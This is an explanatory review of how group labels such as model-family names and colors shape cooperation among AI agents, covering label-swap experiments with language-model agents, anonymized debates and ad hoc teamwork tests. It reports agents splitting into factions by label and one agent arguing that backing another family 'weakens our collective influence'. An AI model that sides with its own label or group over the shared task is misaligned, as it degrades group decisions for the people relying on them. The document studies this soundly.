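Adjusted mutual information (AMI) is about 0 when the clusters match the labels no better than chance, and 1 when they match perfectly. If one teal agent and one coral agent trade places in a perfect match, seven of the nine agents are still grouped by label, but AMI is only 0.44. A value around 0.4 can therefore mean a fairly clear split by label.

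The table shows the average AMI for nine agents in equal groups. For shuffled labels, it compares the same clusters with the labels the agents saw and with their real families.

| | Leader Election | Exclusion | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, real families | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| True names | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Shuffled names, names shown | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Shuffled names, real families | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
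| Shuffled colors, colors shown | 0.28 | 0.95 | Not tested |
| Shuffled colors, real families | −0.03 | −0.05 | Not tested |

The agents didn't split by model family when they saw no labels. When names or colors were shown, they split along those, even when the labels had little to do with the underlying models. The pattern held in larger groups, though it was often weaker. With 25 agents in equal groups and shuffled names, AMI for the names shown was 0.24 in Leader Election and 0.59 in Exclusion, while AMI for the real families was at most 0.07.

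The colors matter because, unlike model family names, they carry no reputation. One agent running on Qwen voted for another Qwen agent because "Qwen models are usually reliable", which is closer to statistical discrimination than to favoritism. But the agents also split by color.

In Leader Election, the split was clearer with true names than with shuffled ones. Agents from the same family may reason alike, which could strengthen a split that the label started. But in Exclusion, shuffled colors produced a sharper split than colors that matched the real families (0.95 against 0.82), so similar reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

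#### What did the labels cost?

Del Giudice and colleagues also compared how well groups did with and without labels. The table gives averages for groups with no labels and groups with true names, counting failed games at their full length. Tokens are the pieces of text the models wrote in their messages and reasoning.

| Task and number of agents | Success | Rounds | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election, 9 | 100% → 96% | 6.9 → 9.8 | 91,000 → 161,000 |
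| Leader Election, 12 | 99% → 86% | 7.2 → 10.5 | 114,000 → 208,000 |
| Leader Election, 25 | 99% → 84% | 7.9 → 10.9 | 216,000 → 403,000 |
| Exclusion, 9 | 100% → 89% | 12.0 → 13.9 | 166,000 → 227,000 |
| Exclusion, 12 | 82.5% → 50% | 17.3 → 18.8 | 219,000 → 295,000 |
| Exclusion, 25 | 8% → 0% | 29.9 → 30.0 | 623,000 → 711,000 |
| GPQA-Diamond, 9 | 82% → 75% | 8.4 → 11.0 | 316,000 → 346,000 |
| GPQA-Diamond, 12 | 72% → 64% | 12.6 → 14.5 | 395,000 → 430,000 |

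Labeled groups did worse on every measure. Shuffled names also hurt performance, though often less than true names did. In Leader Election with nine agents, shuffled names added 20% to the number of rounds, compared with 42% for true names.

One GPQA-Diamond game shows how a label can lead a group to a wrong answer. A Qwen agent had the right answer, B, but backed another Qwen agent whose answer was C. In the next round, the first agent heard only from two Qwen agents, both of which answered C, and it changed its answer to match. The group later elected the agent that the first agent had backed and submitted C.

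### Favoritism or a convenient way to agree?

The agents in these games had to agree on a candidate, and at the start they had little reason to prefer one to another. People in that position often settle on whatever stands out, which game theorists call a *focal point*. The labels may have been focal points for the agents, in which case the agents weren't favoring anyone.

Exclusion makes this reading plausible. When nine agents are in three equal families, the last three agents left win, so one family can win by removing the other two. Agents can therefore use the labels to plan whom to remove. In a game with twelve agents, one agent suggested removing a Gpt agent first because that would shrink the Gpt group while the others stayed the same size. This may be why the splits were much sharper in Exclusion than in Leader Election.

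If all the agents had used the same focal point, however, they wouldn't have split by label. If everyone had followed the votes of the Gpt agents, for example, pairs with the same label in equal groups would have agreed about as often as pairs with different labels. Instead, with nine agents and true names, pairs with the same label agreed 2.5 times as often in Leader Election and 4.7 times as often in Exclusion. These ratios count pairs that never exchanged a message as never agreeing, so they reflect both whom the agents wrote to and whose votes they adopted. A shared focal point should also have helped the groups agree faster, but the labels slowed them down.

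A teal agent may still back another teal agent because it expects other teal agents to do the same. Each label then becomes a focal point for its own group, and competition between the labels slows everyone down. This is similar to Yamagishi's account of favoritism in people, except that the agent expects agreement from its group instead of favors.

Some of the agents' messages sound more like favoritism. In one Leader Election game, an agent labeled Gpt but running on Qwen wrote that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence". But the prompt may have encouraged this. It said the leader would be the group's only channel of communication with humans, speaking for the group and relaying human orders to it. An agent could reasonably infer that it mattered who got the job, even though the game attached no reward to the position.

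People don't always use labels to coordinate. Ozaita, Baronchelli and Sánchez (2022), in *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms*, gave people blue or yellow virtual hats and had them play a game in groups of 10 or 20. In each round, two players each chose one of two actions. Both gained 1 point if they matched and lost half a point if they didn't. Players could see their partner's hat, so they could have settled on one action for blue partners and another for yellow ones. In nearly every session, the whole group settled on one action and ignored the hats, even when players met someone with their own hat color three times out of four.

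The simplest solution to that game is for everyone to take the same action. The language models had a harder problem, with at least nine candidates and no obvious first choice, so labels could help them more. The hat experiment shows that agents can see a label without using it, but it doesn't establish why the language models used theirs.

Two changes to the games would help test whether the agents favor their own group. One is to offer a neutral focal point, such as a suggestion to vote for the lowest-numbered agent if the group is stuck. If the agents use labels only to reach agreement, the factions should then mostly disappear. The other is to remove the need to agree, for example by asking an agent to divide points privately between a teal peer and a coral one. In Chen's experiments, many models favored their own label in a task like this, but those were different models. For now, the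 label swap shows that the names and colors caused the split, but not that the agents wanted their own group to do better.

### What can go wrong with a swap

A label swap can present an agent with something it never encountered in training. If an agent trained with red and blue players doesn't help a green one, it may not have learned how to respond to green. Using only colors from training avoids this, but a helpful blue player is still new to an agent trained with unhelpful blue players. The test shows what the agent does when color and behavior conflict, which may differ from how it weighs them in ordinary play.

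A player's position in a list may still reveal its original team after a color change, as in the StarCraft battles described earlier. Del Giudice and colleagues shuffled the order of the agents in each game and rotated the colors among the families, so that no number or color always went with the same model. They also checked writing style and found that messages from a model's own family were slightly more predictable to it than other messages, whatever labels the agents carried. Since the factions followed the labels, style can't explain them. The models weren't good at recognizing their own family, which they named in only 35% of answers when they had no label. When given a false label, they repeated it in 78% of answers.

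A less obvious problem is that unequal group sizes can force every member of a group to take the same false name. Suppose there are four Gemma agents, three Qwen and two Nemotron, and every agent must carry a false name without changing how often each name appears. The four Gemma agents take four of the five Qwen and Nemotron names, so the other five agents share the four Gemma names and the one remaining name. If the remaining name is Qwen, it must go to a Nemotron agent, and all three Qwen agents are labeled Gemma. If it is Nemotron, it must go to a Qwen agent, and both Nemotron agents are labeled Gemma.

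All the members of a real family carry the same false name, so clusters that follow the names will partly match the real families. In these groups, AMI for the real families was 0.18 in Leader Election and 0.29 in Exclusion, higher than in equal groups. When the researchers used colors instead, they could require every family to have at least two colors and every color to include at least two families. AMI for the real families then fell to 0.01 and −0.12.

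To learn what training usually produces, a researcher needs to test many separately trained agents, rather than one agent many times. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) reports that teams trained with the same algorithm but different random seeds can settle on different conventions and score worse when mixed together. Similarly, one training run might produce an agent that helps red players, and another an agent that helps players of its own color.

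For language models, the equivalent is testing many different models. Del Giudice and colleagues ran each version of the two games 50 times, but with at most five model families. When they left out Gemma, groups of nine with true names still split, but less sharply. In equal groups, AMI fell from 0.53 to 0.27 in Leader Election and from 0.76 to 0.53 in Exclusion. The effect doesn't depend on Gemma alone, but its size depends on which models are in the group.

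An agent that is still learning can adjust to the swapped colors during the test, so researchers usually freeze its network first. But a frozen agent with a memory can still respond to earlier events in the game, and a language model can respond to earlier messages in its prompt, so the cleanest measurement is the first decision after the swap. Testing a behavior rule also requires the agent to have seen its partner act. The researcher can show the agent the same recorded history each time and vary only the color.

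In Del Giudice and colleagues' games, the labels affected whom the agents wrote to in the first round, and those messages shaped the rest of the game. Their results therefore combine the labels' direct effect with its consequences over up to 30 rounds. This combined effect is the right measure of what labels do to a group, but it overstates how much a label matters in any one decision.

### Changing the markers during training

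Designers can also swap labels to keep agents from relying on a marker. If they assign colors at random at the start of every training game, "help red" earns no more than helping at random. Jaderberg and colleagues randomly assigned whole teams to red or blue, which discourages "help red" but leaves "help my own color" just as useful. To remove that rule too, designers have to give teammates different colors in some games. If only teammates share a reward, the agent then needs another way to identify them.

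The evidence for swapping labels is indirect. In the boat race, agents relied on color less when it predicted behavior less well in training. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues conclude that reducing such correlations works, but they warn that it is difficult and costly outside a simulation. Breaking the correlation may also not be enough. In *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, agents preferred their own color even though it predicted nothing. They kept the same color throughout training and had more practice with it. Reassigning colors in every game should even out that practice, but the experiment didn't test this.

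Removing color from training also has a drawback. In the earlier calculation, color was right 95% of the time and each of three behavioral cues was right 80% of the time. The table shows how often three rules would judge a partner correctly if color stayed that reliable and if it stopped predicting anything.

| Rule | Color is 95% accurate | Color predicts nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Go by color alone | 95% | 50% |
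| Go by color unless all three cues contradict it | 96.8% | 75.2% |
| Go by the majority of the three cues | 89.6% | 89.6% |

Compared with an agent that uses both color and behavior, an agent that ignores color scores about 7 points lower when color is reliable and about 14 points higher when it isn't. Randomizing colors makes sense if designers expect the correlation between color and behavior to break down, or if they think it unfair to judge individuals by color at all. It doesn't guarantee the result in the last row of the table, because the agent still has to learn to read behavior, which the boat-race agents had difficulty doing.

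#### Hiding who said what

Designers can instead remove markers from what agents see. Choi, Zhu and Li tested this in *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025), using debates in which several language models answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. The prompt normally tells an agent which earlier answer was its own and which came from a peer. The anonymized version omits this information and shows both answers in random order.

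When an agent and its peer disagreed, the researchers measured how often the agent switched to the peer's answer and how often it kept its own. Their model of the debate treats belief as an amount of evidence for each answer, and every answer the agent reads adds to that evidence. Suppose an agent starts with 4 units of evidence for each of two answers, then adds 3 for its peer's answer and 1 for its own. It will choose the peer's answer 7 times out of 12 and its own 5 times out of 12. If it can't tell whose answer is whose, it has to give them the same weight, and the difference disappears. Comparing debates where the agent can and can't tell them apart therefore shows how much of the difference comes from knowing who said what.

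Showing which agent gave each answer had the largest effect on Qwen-32B with medical questions. It switched to its peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19%, compared with 51% and 49% when answers were anonymous. Across five models and four sets of questions, agents moved toward the peer's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations when identities were shown, so these agents mostly deferred to others instead of favoring themselves.

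Anonymity made Qwen-32B 64% less likely to abandon a correct medical answer for a wrong one, but also 15% less likely to correct a wrong one. Overall accuracy barely changed in the language models where Choi and colleagues compared it. Their model predicts this, because hiding who gave an answer adds no evidence about whether it is right. Hiding identities could reduce accuracy if some agents were more expert. The researchers gave one agent the role of a doctor, but it was no more accurate than a general assistant, so the experiment couldn't measure that loss.

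These debates hid the difference between "me" and "my peer", not between two groups, so Del Giudice and colleagues' unlabeled condition is more direct evidence about group labels. None of the 12 experiments without labels produced factions, while all 24 with true or shuffled family names did. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model names from the agents but keeping them in the software that manages the system for auditing.

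Their unlabeled agents kept their individual numbers, unlike the agents in Choi and colleagues' method. An agent that knows "agent_4" only by number can still remember what agent_4 did and respond to it. If it sees only unsigned messages, it can judge each message but can't learn which agents are reliable. Designers who want agents to cooperate according to behavior should therefore hide the group labels and keep the individual ones.

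## What does an unfamiliar teammate reveal that a label swap cannot?

A label swap can show that an agent responds to behavior, but the behavior may be a habit that only its training partners have. Suppose a red agent's teammates in the maze always step left before they open a gate. The agent could learn to open gates only for players who step left. If a researcher paints one of these teammates blue, the agent still opens the gate, so it seems to judge partners by what they do. But it leaves the gate shut for a helpful stranger of any color who never steps left.

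Testing whether cooperation extends to new partners requires a *foreign-teammate test*, which pairs the agent with a partner it never trained with and controls which marker that partner carries. Many studies examine cooperation with strangers, but nearly all of them leave out the markers.

### Cooperating without a plan

*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) sets out the problem of *ad hoc teamwork*, in which an agent has to work with teammates it has had no chance to coordinate with. Its example is a group of strangers in a park who rush to help an injured cyclist. They all want the same thing, but nobody knows who has a phone or who is trained in first aid, and they don't all speak the same language.

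They also proposed a way to compare two agents. The researcher takes a team that already does a task well, replaces a random member with the first agent, then does the same with the second. The agent whose teams score higher over many trials is the better ad hoc teammate. Since the original team could do the task well, you can't blame a low score on incompetent teammates.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced a stricter problem, *zero-shot coordination*, in which agents that trained separately play together with no time to learn about each other. The paper's example is a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Matching on any of nine levers is worth 1 point, and matching on the tenth is worth 0.9.

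Players who train together can settle on any of the nine better levers and earn 1 point every time. Two strangers who each pick one of those nine at random will match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They should both choose the lever worth 0.9 points, because it's the only one that stands out.

An agent that trains with copies of itself, a method called *self-play*, has no reason to do this. Hu and colleagues' method, *other-play*, randomly relabels interchangeable things, such as the nine equal levers, separately for each player during training. The players then can't base an agreement on a distinction a stranger wouldn't share.

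Researchers tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. The maximum score is 25. Self-play agents averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other training runs. In one pair, an agent hinted a certain color to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play, which shuffled the card colors, raised the average with agents from other runs to 15.32. Adding a second training task, predicting which cards were playable, raised it to 22.07.

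Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) call such arbitrary conventions "handshakes" in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. Stepping left before opening a gate would also be a handshake. An agent that responds to a handshake is responding to behavior, but only behavior that its training group happens to share.

### What current methods achieve

Much of the recent work uses Overcooked, a game in which cooks share a kitchen and a reward. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) used a version with three recipes. Each cook must contribute one ingredient, so the two have to choose the same recipe without talking. Agents succeeded in 100% of games with their training partners and in 18.75% with partners from other training runs. Even agents that preferred the same recipe often failed together, so they must have relied on other conventions too.

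To fix this, the researchers train agents in stages. They start with hand-written cooks that never adapt, then train a set of agents to adapt to those cooks. The final agent trains with the adaptive agents, which no longer learn. Because only one side learns at a time, the two can't develop a private signal together. Agents trained this way lost between 4.9 and 27.7 percentage points when they moved from training partners to unseen ones, compared with 81.25 points for agents that trained together.

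The researchers' own agent succeeded in 82% of games with unseen partners that adapt, compared with 63% for the same network trained only with the hand-written cooks. But the researchers had made the unseen partners by the same procedure as their agent's training partners, with different random seeds. The network trained only with hand-written cooks had not trained with any partner that adapts, so part of the 19-point gain may come from training that more closely resembled the test.

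Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, tested agents with strangers that differed more from their training partners. Their method rewards an agent for steering its team toward the patterns of play that worked best in training. They paired the trained agent with the language model GPT-5-mini, prompted to be agreeable, extraverted or neurotic. The agent averaged 186.9 points, compared with 158.6, 133.7 and 110.6 for three earlier methods that rely mainly on a varied set of training partners. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) also notes that agents trained with a varied population often adapt poorly to partners unlike those they trained with.

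None of these experiments gave the partners a group marker, so they can't show whether an agent would treat the same stranger differently given a different team color.

### Crossing the partner with the marker

A researcher can answer both questions at once by testing every combination of partner and marker. The familiar partner is a teammate from training, and the foreign partner comes from a separate training run. Each partner plays some games with the home marker, the color of the agent's own team in training, and some with the away marker, the color of the agent's opponents in training. As in a label swap, only the agent's view of the color should change.

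The rates below are invented. They show how often the agent helps a partner who needs it.

| | Home marker | Away marker |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar partner | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Foreign partner | 0.80 | 0.35 |

The *marker effect* is the average difference between the two columns:

½ × [(0.90 − 0.40) + (0.80 − 0.35)] = 0.475

The *familiarity effect* is the average difference between the two rows:

½ × [(0.90 − 0.80) + (0.40 − 0.35)] = 0.075

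The *interaction* is the difference between the marker's effect on familiar partners and its effect on foreign ones:

(0.90 − 0.40) − (0.80 − 0.35) = 0.05

Changing the marker therefore changes the rate of helping by an average of 47.5 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for changing the partner. The marker's effect is 5 points larger with familiar partners. This agent decides whom to help mostly by color. It helps a stranger in the home color twice as often as it helps a former teammate in the away color.

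The agent that opens gates for players who step left might help familiar partners 90% of the time and unfamiliar ones 35% of the time, whatever their color. The marker effect would be 0 and the familiarity effect 0.55. A label swap on familiar partners would show only the 90% rate for both colors and miss the drop with unfamiliar ones.

Detecting the smaller effects takes many games. With 100 independent games for each combination, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is about 0.04 for the marker and familiarity effects and about 0.08 for the interaction. The marker effect would be clear, the familiarity effect would be borderline, and the interaction could easily be chance. It would take about 1,150 games per combination for an interaction of 0.05 to be twice its standard error. The researcher also needs several foreign partners, because any one of them might share the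 agent's habits or be unusually hard to work with.

The boat race came close to this design because its test community contained strangers of both colors, but it had no familiar partners for comparison.

### Unwilling, or out of step?

In Hanabi and Overcooked, both players receive the same reward, so an agent gains nothing by withholding help. When agents that do well with their training partners score poorly with each other, the likely cause is mismatched conventions rather than a refusal to help.

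Language models have the same difficulty. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of models a maze to solve, with about half of the map hidden from each. Both had to agree on every move. In one game, two copies of Grok-3 were both trying to help, but one described squares by row and then column, while the other read them as column and then row. The mistake was hard to notice because the start, (1, 1), and the goal, (5, 5), are the same in both systems.

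OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini also did better together when o3 spoke first, averaging 0.77 rather than 0.62 on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal. When o3 opened a conversation, it began by defining the coordinates. Nothing suggests that either model was less willing to help when o3 spoke second. Across the experiment, the odds of a disagreement were 40% lower between copies of a model than between different models. Copies are more likely to describe a maze in the same way, which could explain the difference without any loyalty between them. These models are now old, and newer ones may coordinate better.

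#### Counting attempts

To separate the two causes, a researcher can record attempts to help as well as successes. If a team succeeds only when the agent tries to help, then:

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

Suppose the earlier table shows attempt rates, and that 90% of attempts succeed with a familiar partner but only 30% with a foreign one, because the agent and the foreign partner don't share conventions.

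| Partner and marker | Agent tries to help | Attempts that succeed | Team succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, home | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Familiar, away | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Foreign, home | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Foreign, away | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

If the researcher records only the last column, the familiarity effect rises from 0.075 to 0.41 and the marker effect falls from 0.475 to 0.29. The agent then appears to respond more to familiarity than to color, although its tendency to help hasn't changed. The marker also seems to matter far less with strangers, because most attempts to help them fail whatever their color.

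The marker comparison is still safer than the familiarity comparison, because the same stranger plays in both colors with the same habits. This does not hold for an agent that has learned a different convention for each color.

In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) developed a way to count offers of help, which are actions by one player that make a later action by the other possible. For example, a cook makes an offer by putting an onion on the counter, where the other cook can pick it up. The exchange counts as constructive if the onion contributes to the team's goal and the cooks don't just pass it back and forth.

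Four agents trained to cooperate with strangers each played with a scripted cook that kept putting onions on the counter. Either cook could have made the soup alone. Two of the agents never accepted an onion, and the other two ignored 76% and 89% of the offers. The agent with the highest reward averaged fewer than one constructive exchange per game, so reward was a poor measure of whether the cooks had worked together.

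With human partners, the agents ignored 70–98% of offers in this kitchen, but only 37–41% in one where neither cook could finish a soup alone. An agent that learned to fetch its own onions may ignore one on the counter because it doesn't treat it as an offer, not because it is refusing. The researchers think agents rarely discover cooperative strategies in training if they can do well without them.

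Counting attempts to help can mislead when each player waits for the other to begin. In the three-recipe kitchen, Biswas and colleagues found that agents trained by existing methods committed to a recipe first in only 23–46% of games with adaptive partners, and some pairs got stuck. Each agent would have looked unhelpful if the researchers had counted only first moves. A scripted partner that always moves first avoids this problem by giving the agent a clear opportunity to help.

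### Which partners should the test include?

Partners can differ in helpfulness as well as familiarity. If the unfamiliar partner is helpful and the familiar one isn't, the measured effect of familiarity also includes the effect of helpfulness. The test therefore needs a helpful and an unhelpful version of each. The table shows what three simple rules predict when all four partners have the home marker and the agent has already seen how they behave.

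| Partner | "Help the home color" | "Help partners with familiar habits" | "Help those who help" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful familiar | Open | Open | Open |
| Unhelpful familiar | Open | Open | Leave shut |
| Helpful stranger | Open | Leave shut | Open |
| Unhelpful stranger | Open | Leave shut | Leave shut |

The helpful stranger shows whether cooperation extends beyond the training group. The unhelpful familiar partner shows whether the agent notices when someone it knows stops helping. Without the unhelpful stranger, an agent that helps every newcomer would seem to have good judgment. Repeating all four tests with the away marker distinguishes an agent that follows the home color from one that helps everybody.

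The researcher can create a familiar but unhelpful partner by taking a former teammate and blocking only its helpful action, such as opening the gate. A former opponent given the team's color would be a less precise control, because its movements may differ in other ways.

Researchers should also check that the helpful stranger succeeds with its own teammates, which shows that it can do the task, and with several other partners, which shows that its help doesn't depend on a handshake learned with those teammates. A stranger may also be willing to help but unable to. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) includes cooks that can't pick up vegetables and cooks that can't handle plates. An agent that gives up on such a partner may be judging its ability correctly.

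In games where players have separate rewards, a stranger may also have different goals. Du and colleagues point out that an agent then has to cooperate with partners who reciprocate while protecting itself from those who would exploit it. Leaving the gate shut for an unhelpful stranger is good judgment in such a game, so not every refusal is evidence of bias.

### What does a human teammate add?

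A human is an unfamiliar teammate whose behavior didn't come from a training procedure. People adapt to an agent while it adapts to them, and they bring expectations from ordinary life about what counts as an offer or a request. They can also hide an agent's failings. For example, if the agent stands idle, a person may do its share of the work, so the team still scores well.

Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board-game club to play Hanabi with two agents. The self-play agent, which they had picked because it did well with unfamiliar partners, averaged 20.99 points with agents trained the same way from other random seeds but 9.15 with people. The other-play agent averaged 15.75 with people, also well below what it could score with other agents. Some of the drop may reflect the club members' skill, since they knew the game but weren't experts.

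Tests with unfamiliar artificial partners can also rank agents in the wrong order. In a 2025 study, Biswas and colleagues tested the same four agents with a learned model of human behavior and with university students. The table shows the agents' average rewards in the kitchen where cooperation was optional, with each agent named after its training method.

| Agent | With a model of human behavior | With people |
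|---|---|---|
| HSP | 160 | 41 |
| MEP | 140 | 50 |
| COLE | 100 | 76 |
| FCP | 100 | 23 |

The agents' rankings are safer to compare than their scores, which also depend on how long each game lasts. COLE ranked first with people but tied for last with the model. HSP ranked first with the model and third with people, so a developer who used the model to choose an agent would have picked HSP instead of COLE.

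The three-recipe kitchen gave a more encouraging result. Biswas and colleagues had 25 people cook with their agent and with PACE, the strongest existing method they tested. The teams delivered the dish in 79.6% of games with the new agent and 52.0% with PACE. These rates are close to the 82% and 56% that the two agents achieved with artificial partners. The artificial partners may have predicted the results with people better here because they adapted to the agent, as people do, but the researchers needed a study with people to confirm that the results matched.

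People may also judge a teammate by more than the score. In Sheng and Paleja's study with 30 people, the new agent significantly outscored both comparison agents in one of three kitchens when it worked with one person, and in a different kitchen when it worked with two. Participants still trusted the machine teammates less than the human ones.
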